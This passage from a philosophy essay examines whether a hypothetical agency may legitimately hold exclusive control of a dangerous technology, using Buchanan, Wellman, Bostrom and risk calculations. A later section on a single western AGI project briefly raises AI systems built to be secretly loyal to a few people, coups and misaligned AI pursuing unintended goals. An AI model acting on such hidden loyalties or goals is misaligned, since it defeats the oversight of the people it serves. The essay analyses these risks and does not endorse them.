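The Agency's defenders also face the problem that Buchanan's argument is about a monopoly on rules, not on use of the technology. A government can monopolise food-safety law without running every kitchen, and a world body could similarly monopolise the rules for the technology while letting many laboratories use it. To justify exclusive control, the defenders would have to replace step 4 with the claim that protecting people's rights requires a single operator. This might be true if inspectors could never distinguish a safe laboratory from a dangerous one, but nothing in Buchanan's argument shows that a single operator is necessary.

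### Democracy where it is available

Buchanan rejects even a benevolent dictatorship with good methods because, if we are all fundamentally equal, someone has to explain why only some of us get to make and enforce the laws. A ruler who answers that the laws protect everyone equally has described the laws but not explained why he gets to make them. Buchanan concludes that where institutions for democratic authorisation are available, only a democratic government can be legitimate.

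Buchanan's theory is therefore not purely instrumental. If two governments protected rights equally well but only one had a democratic mandate, he would call the other illegitimate, whereas a pure instrumentalist would have no reason to prefer the democratic one.

Buchanan notes that the argument depends on one of two assumptions. Either democracy can protect everyone's basic interests as well as the alternatives can, or an equal say is so important that people should have it even when it makes that protection worse. He finds the second, stronger assumption more problematic and relies on the first, which he thinks opponents of democracy have not refuted.

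This seems reasonable for an ordinary state. A defender of the Agency could argue that the technology is an exception, because a council of nearly two hundred governments might take weeks to respond to an accident that kills people in hours. If so, Buchanan's defence of democracy would need the assumption he chose not to rely on. But slowness in an emergency is a poor reason to deny outsiders a vote on the Agency's budget, its priorities or the choice of its director.

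The founders might also say that democratic authorisation isn't available, since there is no world parliament to provide it. Buchanan allows that where such institutions are missing, as in a collapsed state, a body can have minimal legitimacy if it meets his three conditions. A salient candidate may attract support simply because, as Waldron pointed out, it already has more support than its rivals. But the natural duty that justifies supporting such a body also requires people to help build democratic processes where they are lacking. An Agency that used its power to keep outsiders off the council permanently would work against the duty that its own legitimacy rests on.

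### Rawls's natural duty and Wellman's rescue

Buchanan calls his duty "robust" to distinguish it from the natural duty of justice in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He describes Rawls's duty as requiring only that we support just institutions that already exist and apply to us. The two duties are closer than Buchanan suggests, because Rawls also says we should help to establish just arrangements that don't yet exist when we can do so without much sacrifice.

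Both are called natural because people have them without having promised or agreed to anything. This makes them attractive to the Agency, which never obtained the outsiders' consent. But the duty is owed only to just institutions, so the Agency's defenders must show that it is just before they can appeal to the duty. Even then, outsiders could support the Agency while still operating their own laboratories, for example by paying towards its running costs, reporting accidents and admitting inspectors.

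In his 1996 article *Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy*, Wellman argues from the duty of rescue that a state may coerce people without their consent, as long as it provides vitally important benefits that would be unavailable without it and does not impose unreasonable burdens on the people it coerces. This argument is known as the samaritan account.

In Wellman's example, Beth will die unless she reaches a hospital, and Alice can get her there only by taking Carolyn's car without permission. Alice may take it, because Carolyn has a duty to help Beth if the burden on her is reasonable. Wellman thinks a state may use its subjects' money and obedience in the same way.

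This model can justify some of what the Agency does. If an outsider's reactor is about to explode and only the Agency can shut it down, the Agency's engineers may presumably break the lock. But Alice's permission to take the car lasts only until Beth reaches the hospital, and Alice never had it if a taxi was waiting outside. It certainly doesn't entitle her to forbid Carolyn to drive her own sick neighbours to hospital. Exclusive control resembles forbidding Carolyn to drive at least as much as it resembles taking the car. To justify it, the founders would have to show something equivalent to Carolyn being such a dangerous driver that her neighbours are safer waiting for Alice.

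Wellman's work on secession supports the same conclusion. In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), he argues that a group may leave even a state that has never treated it unjustly, as long as the group and the remaining state can each perform the functions that justify having a state. By analogy, a group of outsiders that could run the technology safely without making anyone else less safe would have a strong case for withdrawing from the Agency's control.

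Buchanan objects that Wellman's two conditions are not enough for legitimacy. A state could meet them while rescuing people by methods that violate rights, or after overthrowing a legitimate government, so Buchanan's own conditions rule out both. He also argues that Wellman faces a problem however he defines "peril". If it means physical danger, the argument justifies only a minimal state that keeps people safe, not the liberal state Wellman wants to defend. If it means the violation of any human right, the argument needs a whole theory of rights and loses the simplicity of the rescue case.

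This dilemma is less serious for the Agency than for Wellman, because the Agency claims power over one physical danger and might need only a justification limited to physical danger. The objection about methods still applies fully to the Agency.

### Brinkmann: legitimacy as permission

Matthias Brinkmann would keep justice as the measure but drop the separate requirement of democracy. His book *An Instrumentalist Theory of Political Legitimacy* (2024) defends an instrumentalism that he intends to cover bodies such as the European Union as well as states. Reviewing the book, Fabian Wendt (2025) contrasts it with the mainstream view that political institutions are legitimate if and only if they have a right to rule. According to Hans Oberdiek's review for *Choice* (2025), Brinkmann argues that political power is morally permissible to the extent that it promotes justice effectively.

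Legitimacy in this sense requires neither authority nor a duty to obey. Consent, democracy and fair procedures are valuable insofar as they help promote justice, but none of them justifies power by itself. If a council of twelve secured more justice than a council of all states, the outsiders' lack of a vote would not be a separate objection to it.

This makes legitimacy easier for the Agency to achieve but also less valuable. Like an army occupying a territory after a just war, the Agency might be justified in enforcing the ban without having a right to outsiders' compliance.

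Brinkmann also devotes a chapter to indirect instrumentalism, the view that rules and institutions should be judged by their results, and single acts by whether they follow the rules that pass. If every act were instead judged directly by its results, the legitimacy of power would depend on each decision separately.

Direct and indirect tests can give different results when the Agency closes a perfectly safe laboratory. The closure fails a direct test because it protected nobody and deprived some patients of treatment. It passes an indirect test if the general rule "close every outside laboratory" promotes justice better than other rules the Agency could follow. The rule might do so if case-by-case decisions led to bribery, or if inspectors made so many mistakes that exceptions were dangerous.

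The indirect version also helps explain what is wrong with vigilante action. Suppose a neighbouring state bombs a dangerous laboratory and happens to save thousands of lives. The bombing may have promoted justice when judged directly, but it looks much worse on the indirect version, because a practice of letting each state bomb whichever laboratories it considers dangerous would probably be disastrous.

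As with Bentham's test of laws, though, the rule that the Agency may operate could pass while the ban on outsiders fails. Whether the ban passes depends heavily on which other rules we compare it with.

Oberdiek praises the book highly but points out, as Brinkmann acknowledges, that it gives no definitive account of justice beyond saying that it would be broadly liberal. This may not matter much when we judge a government that tortures its critics, since every liberal theory condemns that. It matters more for the Agency, because liberals disagree about whether people in one country are entitled to an equal share of a technology that another country developed, and the Agency's legitimacy could depend on the answer. Brinkmann (2023) also argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that injustice can defeat legitimacy and still be hard to detect, so the outsiders could not always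 tell whether the Agency met the standard of justice.

Buchanan raises a deeper challenge to any purely instrumental view. He asks why, if a political system should express equal concern for everyone, it should do so only in the content of its laws and not also in how people make them. An instrumentalist can answer that equal concern means securing justice for each person by whatever procedure works best. Someone living under the ban might accept this answer from a council that had some reason to notice when the procedure stopped working for outsiders.

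### A standard for global institutions

The theories discussed so far were written mainly for states. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, which they deliberately make weaker than a standard of justice. People disagree about what global justice requires, so they could never agree to support an institution if it first had to be fully just. Even if they agreed, withholding support from every imperfect institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work.

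| Requirement | What it involves | Difficulty for the Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of democratic states | Democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent | Democratic outsiders never consented |
| Minimal moral acceptability | The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including physical security, liberty and subsistence | Raids and detentions could violate them |
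| Comparative benefit | It provides benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and no acceptable alternative would do significantly better at a reasonable cost of switching | A licensing scheme might do better |
| Integrity | Its conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals | It might excuse founders' laboratories from rules that outsiders must follow |
| Accountability | People can get the information to judge it, impose sanctions on it, and challenge the terms on which it answers to them | Only the founders can impose sanctions |

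For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more fully it meets the standards of minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and integrity. They do not treat any of these as strictly necessary, so an institution that lacked integrity might still be legitimate if it provided important protection for basic rights and the alternatives were even worse.

Comparative benefit is a more stable test than maximising, because an alternative counts against the Agency only if it is *significantly* better and the transition to it would not be too burdensome. But if the Agency steadfastly refused to improve when it easily could, Buchanan and Keohane would take this as evidence that its managers were incompetent or did not really care about the benefits.

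Their main example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food during the sanctions of the 1990s. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. The programme had a humane purpose and extensive formal oversight, as the Agency would, but neither prevented the corruption.

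An institution can also be accountable to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its policies affect. An Agency that reported faithfully to twelve parliaments would have the same defect, however democratic its founders were. Democracies also tend to be richer than the states they leave out.

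Buchanan and Keohane still presume an institution illegitimate if rights-respecting democracies withhold their consent. They allow exceptions, and would not let a democracy waging an unjust war veto an institution set up to restrain it. The Agency could perhaps claim a similar exception for a democracy that insisted on running a reckless installation, but an exception for every democracy outside the founding twelve would be hard to justify.

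Outsiders seldom know enough to check an institution's claims, so Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to release information that independent groups can collect and interpret. If an institution persistently refuses, outsiders can reasonably assume the worst, like a used-car buyer whose seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. Transparency is harder when the technology is dangerous, because the Agency will have real reasons to keep some designs secret. But it need not hide accident rates, how cures are distributed or the reasons for closing a laboratory.

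Even if the Agency fully met Buchanan and Keohane's standard, it would not thereby be entitled to exclusive control. An institution that meets the standard has a right to make rules and seek compliance with them, and others have moral reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. Exclusive control would also require a justification for using coercion to keep other actors from operating in the institution's domain. In a footnote, Buchanan and Keohane describe a stronger conception of legitimacy, usually applied by philosophers to states, that includes this justification. They consider it too strong for global governance institutions, which generally do not wield coercive power or claim that much authority.

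Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", which means assuming that an institution has a duty to do something merely because it could and nobody else is doing it. The Agency's ban stopped a laboratory from finishing the treatment for a disease that kills 40,000 people a year in one outsider country. The Agency could say that its ability to develop the treatment doesn't oblige it to do so, but its ban is the reason nobody else is developing it. A body that blocks other people's efforts to save lives has a responsibility that a bystander with the same resources would not have.

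### Slow diffusion as an injustice

Patents raise a milder version of this problem. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane (2009) argue in *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation* that it can be unjust for a powerful innovation to spread too slowly. They start from extreme deprivation, such as hunger or serious preventable disease, because most theories of justice condemn it when people have neither chosen nor deserved it. Such deprivation continues when a vaccine exists but never reaches the poor.

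Slow diffusion can also create new injustices among people who are not poor. Suppose most people took drugs that let them cooperate in far more complex ways, and a few had no access to them. Those few might be unable to take part in their society's most important work, much as a wheelchair user can't enter a courthouse that has no ramp. A new communications technology could likewise give its owners unfair influence over politics. Buchanan and colleagues count serious inequality of political power as an injustice even if it leaves nobody destitute. American women who could not vote before 1920, for example, suffered an injustice whether rich or poor.

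For technologies that patents keep expensive, they propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation. It would first warn a company privately that its product was spreading too slowly, then publicly if nothing changed. As a last resort, it could authorise particular countries to let other firms make the product for between one and perhaps ten years. The owner would receive a fair price, somewhere between nothing and the full monopoly value. An Assembly of 32 members could take these decisions, with seats divided equally among industrialised countries, developing countries, non-governmental organisations and innovating firms. Immediate action would require a supermajority of the whole Assembly and majorities in three of the four groups, so that no group had a veto.

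For the Agency, this would mean letting a laboratory in the outsider country finish the missing treatment, perhaps with permission limited to ten years and to patients there. The Agency could carry on with everything else, but it would lose exclusive control over that use of the technology.

The analogy is limited because a bad copy of the Agency's technology might kill people nearby, whereas copying a malaria drug reduces the owner's profits. Buchanan and colleagues count serious threats to physical security among extreme deprivations, so their own principles can count against the diffusion of a deadly technology. They are sceptical of prohibition, partly because an innovation's effects are so hard to predict and partly because banned research tends to move to countries with weaker rules. But they are discussing bans on innovations that might worsen inequality, and uncertainty about a technology's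 effects is a weaker reason to allow it when the possible harm is physical destruction.

The Agency might therefore offer to share the cures and keep the technology. Distributing the cures by need, as in policy C, could meet the complaint about deprivation. It would not settle who should decide which diseases to study first, or whether to suspend deliveries to a country that broke the ban. An outsider government that depended on the Agency for medicines would have to think carefully before opposing the founders on trade or fishing rights. This inequality of power would remain even if the founders never made a threat and the outsiders received every dose on time.

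Letting outsiders run installations would end the Agency's exclusive control, but giving them seats on the council, with enough votes to affect its decisions, would not. The Agency would remain the only operator and would have to answer to the people the ban affects. Justice might require the founders to share power over the Agency even where sharing the technology is too dangerous.

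## The argument that one holder is safer than several

On every account so far, the founders' hardest task is to explain why even a careful outsider must stay out. Their best explanation is that the danger depends on how many bodies have the technology as well as on how careful each of them is. The full argument runs like this:

1. Misuse of the technology, or an accident with it, could cause a catastrophe.
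2. A catastrophe becomes more likely as more bodies hold the technology.
3. One holder can keep everyone else out at an acceptable cost.
4. One holder will not do comparable harm itself.
5. No less restrictive arrangement works as well.
6. Therefore, exclusive control has better results than any feasible alternative.

A maximiser such as Arneson could infer directly from this conclusion that the Agency is legitimate. The founders also don't need to claim that they are better than anyone else to make this argument. They can grant that every outside laboratory is as well run as their own and still object to there being five of them. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to decide which body should be the holder.

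### Why more holders might mean more danger

Suppose any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead, changing the climate for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to show that a group can take harmful actions too often even if all its members want what is best for everyone. When each member can act alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for the rest, and that member's estimate of the action's value tends to be too high.

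In their model, an action has an unknown true value *v*. Each of *N* bodies estimates it with an independent random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If *v* is negative, each body has some probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose *v* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single body then wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four bodies and 97% with twenty.

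This gives the founders a good objection to letting each country license its own laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone defers to national law, the curse recurs among nations, because a dangerous project can go ahead in whichever country has the most optimistic regulator.

But leaving the decision to one body doesn't improve that body's judgement. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that only the tallest person in the group may decide. The rule removes the bias towards action but leaves everyone subject to the tallest person's mistakes. A majority vote is much safer. With the same numbers, five bodies acting independently have a 58% chance of a wrongful action, but only about a 3% chance if they vote and respect the result, because at least three of them have to make the same mistake. The improvement is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes, for example because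 they all learned from the same textbooks. Someone might have to enforce the vote, but enforcing a joint decision is different from enforcing one body's sole right to use the technology.

Bodies that understand the unilateralist's curse can also protect themselves against it without voting. In one version of the model, each of two bodies should act only if its estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore argues that the curse does not afflict every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation, which typically requires knowing or estimating how many others are in the same position.

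They also concede that history may count against their argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. They reply that people in the past may have been far too deferential to authority, so the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independence. This may be true, but the Agency's ban would stop good initiatives as well as bad ones, including the treatment that could save 40,000 people a year.

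Several holders may also be more dangerous than one because they may race. A laboratory that fears losing to a competitor has a motive to skip safety tests, which makes each laboratory more dangerous than it would be alone. The motive is especially strong if the winner takes everything. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) assumes that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets a decisive strategic advantage from it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The paper questions whether AGI would give such an advantage and whether a rival is racing or will be.

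If the first body to master the technology can forbid everyone else from using it, coming first is worth much more. The prospect of exclusive control could therefore cause a race to master the technology first.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The most general support for the argument comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't put a ball back, so our present strategy is to hope that the urn contains no black ones.

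Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing very dangerous things, the world can't reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

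The number of holders matters more for some kinds of black ball than for others. Bostrom imagines "easy nukes", a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would do it, so every additional person with the materials adds danger. In his "safe first strike" case, a weapon lets whoever attacks first escape retaliation. Two frightened states are then enough for a disaster, and leaving only one with the weapon would help a great deal. But he also imagines a physics experiment that destroys the planet even though everyone involved had good reason to think it safe, and a single careful holder might run that experiment too.

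Bostrom's general remedies are policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can stop any state. A world institution could abolish a dangerous weapon and inspect everyone, or it could keep some weapons itself in case a state tried to rebuild them. Only the option of keeping weapons resembles exclusive control.

He adds that, under the hypothesis, one superpower could in theory stabilize the world by becoming dominant and imposing a solution on everyone else in an emergency, even if its means were not fully legitimate. So someone who is sure that the world is vulnerable still needs a theory of legitimacy to say whether the superpower has any right to do this.

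### The risk in numbers

The risk of catastrophe can rise sharply with the number of holders. Suppose each holder has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe over twenty years is 18% with one holder and 63% with five.

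| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder at 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Five independent holders at 1% each | 4.9% | 63% |
| One holder at 1%, plus a 3.9% yearly chance of equally grave abuse | 4.9% | 63% |
| Five regulated holders at 0.2% each | 1% | 18% |
| Five holders at 0.5% each, because they check one another | 2.5% | 39% |
| Five holders at 1% each, with most of the risk from a shared flaw | 1.8% | 30% |
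| No holder, under a ban that everyone obeys | 0% | 0% |

The founders can fairly say that it would take a great deal of misconduct to close the gap between 18% and 63%. The chance of the Agency turning on the people it protects would have to be 3.9% a year, or 55% over twenty years. If racing raised the risk from each of the five holders to 2% a year, their combined risk over the same period would be 87%, and the Agency's advantage would be larger.

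Regulation can also offset the extra risk of having several holders. If inspectors reduce each holder's yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, five holders are about as safe as one unregulated holder. Inspectors might reduce the Agency's risk too, and five holders would then again be more dangerous than one. But a small remaining difference might be worth accepting for the sake of extra cures or to avoid excluding anyone.

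The calculation treats the holders' risks as independent, which exaggerates the effect of adding holders if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that 0.8 percentage points of each holder's 1% risk come from a fault in a design they all use. The fault makes all of them fail or none, so a second holder doesn't double the risk, and five holders give a 30% chance of catastrophe. If the whole risk came from the shared fault, the chance would be 18% with either one holder or five, although a failure at five sites might be worse than a failure at one.

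Ignorance about how dangerous the technology is has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is harmless and a 50% chance that each holder adds a 2% risk of catastrophe a year. The chance of catastrophe over twenty years is then 17% with one holder and 43% with five. Much of the danger now depends on whether the technology is harmless, which limiting the number of holders does not change.

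Holders may also restrain one another. A rival's engineers can recognise a bad design, and a rival government can punish abuse. If mutual checks halved each holder's risk to 0.5% a year, five holders would give a 39% chance of catastrophe over twenty years. A 1.5% yearly chance of grave abuse by the Agency, or about 26% over the same period, would then be enough to cancel its advantage. But whether rivals restrain each other depends on the technology. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" case, a holder's reason to attack is that it has a rival.

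The comparison looks quite different if the baseline is no holder. If the Agency saved 3 million lives a year, it would save 60 million in twenty years. An 18% chance of a catastrophe that killed more than about 330 million people would outweigh that in expectation, even ignoring the cures lost afterwards. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well over a billion deaths. So the case for prohibiting the technology to everyone, including the founders, gets stronger the more terrible they say it is.

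The founders' best answer is that nobody can enforce a ban that includes them. But the Agency's own ban needs to keep every outsider from using the technology, so the founders can't say that exclusion works now but would fail if they stopped too. They might show that inspectors need the technology to find or disable hidden installations. This would justify keeping some of it for enforcement, but not necessarily for a programme to cure diseases.

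The risk depends on time as much as on the number of holders. One holder operating for a hundred years runs the same 63% risk of catastrophe as five holders operating for twenty. Unless the Agency becomes safer over time, exclusive control mostly postpones the catastrophe, though the delay is still valuable if people use it to find protections.

### Keeping everyone else out

The burden of excluding others depends heavily on what the technology requires. If it needs a scarce input, the holder can control that input and mostly leave people alone. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government that monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect ban anyone else from training the most advanced AI models.

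If the ingredients are everywhere, the holder has to watch people instead. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The expense is probably the smallest drawback, since people would lose almost all their privacy and a despot who took over the system would be very hard to remove.

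This is a problem for the founders, because the technologies that are easiest to build are the ones where additional holders pose the most danger, and they are also the hardest to keep from people. The founders' argument is stronger for a technology that requires a large, visible factory, though it would have fewer potential holders anyway.

Exclusion can also fail without anyone noticing. If the ban drove two laboratories underground and secrecy raised their risk to 2% a year each, they would cancel almost all the safety advantage of having one open holder instead of five. The secret may not last either. Bostrom imagines a ban on nuclear physics in the world of easy nukes and expects graduate students to work out what the authorities were hiding, employees to let it slip, and foreign scientists to discover it independently. The real American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The founders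 therefore need to estimate how long the ban would hold as well as how well it would work at first.

### The case of a single western AGI project

A single holder of AI might do comparable harm itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the technology improved fast enough. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology or interest group that captured it might never let anyone try an alternative. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects that a handful of companies are starting to decide who may work on it and what research they may do.

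Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, weighs this danger against the benefits. It compares the present situation, where several companies are trying to build AGI, with one where the US government merges them or shuts down all but the leader. The resulting project would not have exclusive control worldwide, since China could continue its own work, but the comparison still tests several of the founders' premises.

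The note finds that a merger would reduce racing between western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising its own efforts, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and a government that had merged the companies to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

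The effect of a single project on information security is also uncertain. Thieves want a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke serious attacks earlier. If it grew very large, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate companies combined.

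The note is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would probably work more closely with the government, and a few people could more easily build AI systems secretly loyal to them. These changes would make a coup more likely. The government could impose checks and balances, but it could also remove them, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep offering people something they want.

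Forethought finds it "very unclear" overall whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if, among other reasons, the government could secure one project but not several, or regulation failed to stop companies from racing. It also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10% and says it hasn't modelled the trade-off between the risks. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is much more likely to kill everyone could accept most of the analysis and still prefer one project.

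Readers who replied to the note online argued that one holder is safer. One of them compared each new AGI system to a draw from Bostrom's urn, with more projects meaning more draws. He argued that people should draw as seldom as possible because a single bad system could do more damage than a good one could prevent. He also argued that having more projects could make theft more likely, even if each project were harder to steal from. If a thief had a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project but a 33% chance with each of three, the chance of at least one theft would be about 70%.

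The authors answered that more projects would also mean more attempts to make AI safe. Five projects of which two succeed may well be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of success, since the successful ones could share their method or show regulators that safe development is possible. On theft, they replied that security has to be good enough, not as good as possible, and guessed that the government could provide good enough security for two to five projects. *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately presents only the worries about a single project, but it grants that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

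The critic also suggested that rules strict enough to prevent a race would themselves amount to centralisation. The authors reserved that word for a world where only one project carries out the main stage of training, which again distinguishes a monopoly on the rules from a monopoly on the technology. The note proposes a compromise in which one project trains and tests the basic models, while many private companies adapt them and sell access.

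In a later exchange, one author said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six. This view is coherent. Suppose that each holder has a 1% yearly risk of accident, and that the yearly risk of grave abuse is 3% with one holder, 1% with two and 0.5% with five. Over twenty years, the total risk is 56% with one holder, 45% with two and 67% with five. The founders could then be right that five holders are too many but wrong that there should be only one.

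### The evidence the founders would need

The numbers in these examples are invented, and the founders would have to replace them with estimates. The accident rate would be the hardest to estimate. A laboratory with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe has an 82% chance of avoiding one for twenty years, and a laboratory with a 0.2% risk has a 96% chance. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which risk a laboratory has, even though the higher risk would require exclusive control and the lower one could be managed by regulation. Inspectors would have to study more frequent events, such as small leaks and failed safety tests, and estimate how often these could lead to a catastrophe.

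The founders would also need to know how often the laboratories' failures share a cause, how many hidden laboratories the ban would create, and how bodies with comparable power have behaved when nobody could stop them. An estimate that counts only accidents could make the Agency look good only because it leaves out the harm that comes from having a single holder.

There is some evidence about less restrictive arrangements. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.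 Neither example proves that states would show similar restraint with a technology that could give them military power. But the founders would have to explain why such arrangements would fail in their case before claiming that only exclusive control works.

Such comparisons become harder once the Agency has shut down every other laboratory, because there are no other records to compare with its own. The founders could first gather some of the evidence by licensing a few outside laboratories for a limited period under strict inspection. If even that trial were too dangerous, they would need good evidence of the danger, and that evidence would also have to cover the risk of letting the Agency operate.

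## Why this body and no other

Suppose the founders gather the evidence they need, and everyone accepts that a single holder would be safest. Ten outsider states then form a Consortium, with engineers as good as the Agency's and the same safety code, and propose it as the single holder. The founders' argument about accidents and races now supports the Consortium as much as the Agency.

This is the particularity problem that Simmons raised about states, in a more severe form. Someone with a duty to support good institutions can support a dozen good governments at once, for instance by obeying their laws when visiting. Only one body can have exclusive control, so anyone who supports the Agency's claim has to oppose the Consortium's.

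### The duty to support just institutions

In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Waldron (1993) tries to solve the problem for states by defending Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions against two objections. First, if New Zealand and France are both just, the duty seems to bind a French citizen to New Zealand's institutions as much as to France's. Second, Rawls limits the duty to institutions that "apply to us" without explaining what makes an institution apply to someone. A rebel movement can appoint officials and issue laws for a whole country, but it can't bind people merely by announcing that the laws apply to them.

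Simmons illustrates the second objection with an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, founded by a group in Montana. It circulates papers, creates jobs, pays unemployment benefits, and divides the gains and burdens fairly. It then expands eastward and asks Simmons for dues. He thinks he owes it nothing, however just it is. An outside government that receives a list of prohibited methods from the Agency is in a similar position.

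Waldron replies that an institution can operate justly without doing anything that justice requires. If the people in Montana were helping the homeless, and the homeless were entitled to that help, Waldron thinks we might well have to send them a cheque. Justice surely requires someone to prevent a catastrophe, so the Agency has a better claim than the Institute. But Waldron assumes that the organisation for the homeless is effective and has no competitor. Once the Consortium is ready to do the same job as the Agency, each has a competitor, so neither meets that condition.

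To answer the first objection, Waldron distinguishes between insiders and outsiders. You are an insider to an institution if part of its purpose is to do justice to your claims. New Zealand's welfare system exists to settle what the country's residents owe one another, so residents must accept its officials' rulings. Outsiders have only a duty not to undermine it.

Waldron's example is the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents blew up in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing an activist. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. He thinks obstructing the courts was a wrong in addition to the bombing, even though the officials had never agreed to respect those courts or benefited from them.

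By the same principle, the Consortium may not bribe the Agency's inspectors or sabotage its installations. The principle does not stop the Consortium from building its own installations. Similarly, it required French officials not to interfere with the courts in Auckland, but it did not require them to close the courts in Paris.

The founders could try to stretch the duty not to interfere into a duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a baseball player who ignores the umpire in effect interferes with the umpire's work, so disobedience can amount to interference. But this applies only to players in that umpire's game. People who start another game in the next park can ignore the umpire without interfering.

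A better argument would be that everyone outside the Agency is an insider in Waldron's sense, because the Agency exists to protect them too. They might then have to accept its rulings, but only if it gave their claims the same weight as the founders' claims. Waldron adds that most of us don't consider an institution just unless the people under its jurisdiction can vote on disputed questions of justice. In a footnote, he says that if someone in Bangladesh disrupted a rich country's institutions to bring about a fair worldwide distribution, there might be no moral basis for condemning the disruption.

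Critics doubt that Waldron has solved the problem even for states. *Obey the Just States?*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that the argument looks circular. "One person, one vote" covers only citizens, and states made the rule and then appointed themselves to administer it. *Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) argues that the distinction between insiders and outsiders fails unless Waldron adds a theory of fairness.

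Waldron has a partial answer to the charge of circularity. On his reading, Kant's duty to enter a state applies first among near neighbours, whose conflicts are the most frequent and dangerous. The boundaries then depend on who endangers whom, not on what a government decides. A technology that can kill millions at a distance makes everyone a near neighbour, so this reasoning supports one set of rules for the whole world, but it gives no reason to prefer the Agency's rules to the Consortium's.

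### The annexation objection

Philosophers of territory have argued over a very similar problem. Taylor, in *Territorial Jurisdiction*, defends functionalism, the view that a state's rights over its territory rest solely on how well it performs the functions morality requires of it. Critics test the view with what Taylor calls ideal takeovers, in which one state takes control of another's territory without violence, respects everyone's rights and then governs justly. Functionalism seems to imply that the new ruler gains full rights over the territory, but most people think it has simply taken somebody else's country.

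*The Irrelevance of History* defends a pure form of functionalism. It reports the critics' complaint that functionalist theories explain, at best, why we need states, but not why one particular state should have exclusive jurisdiction over a particular place.

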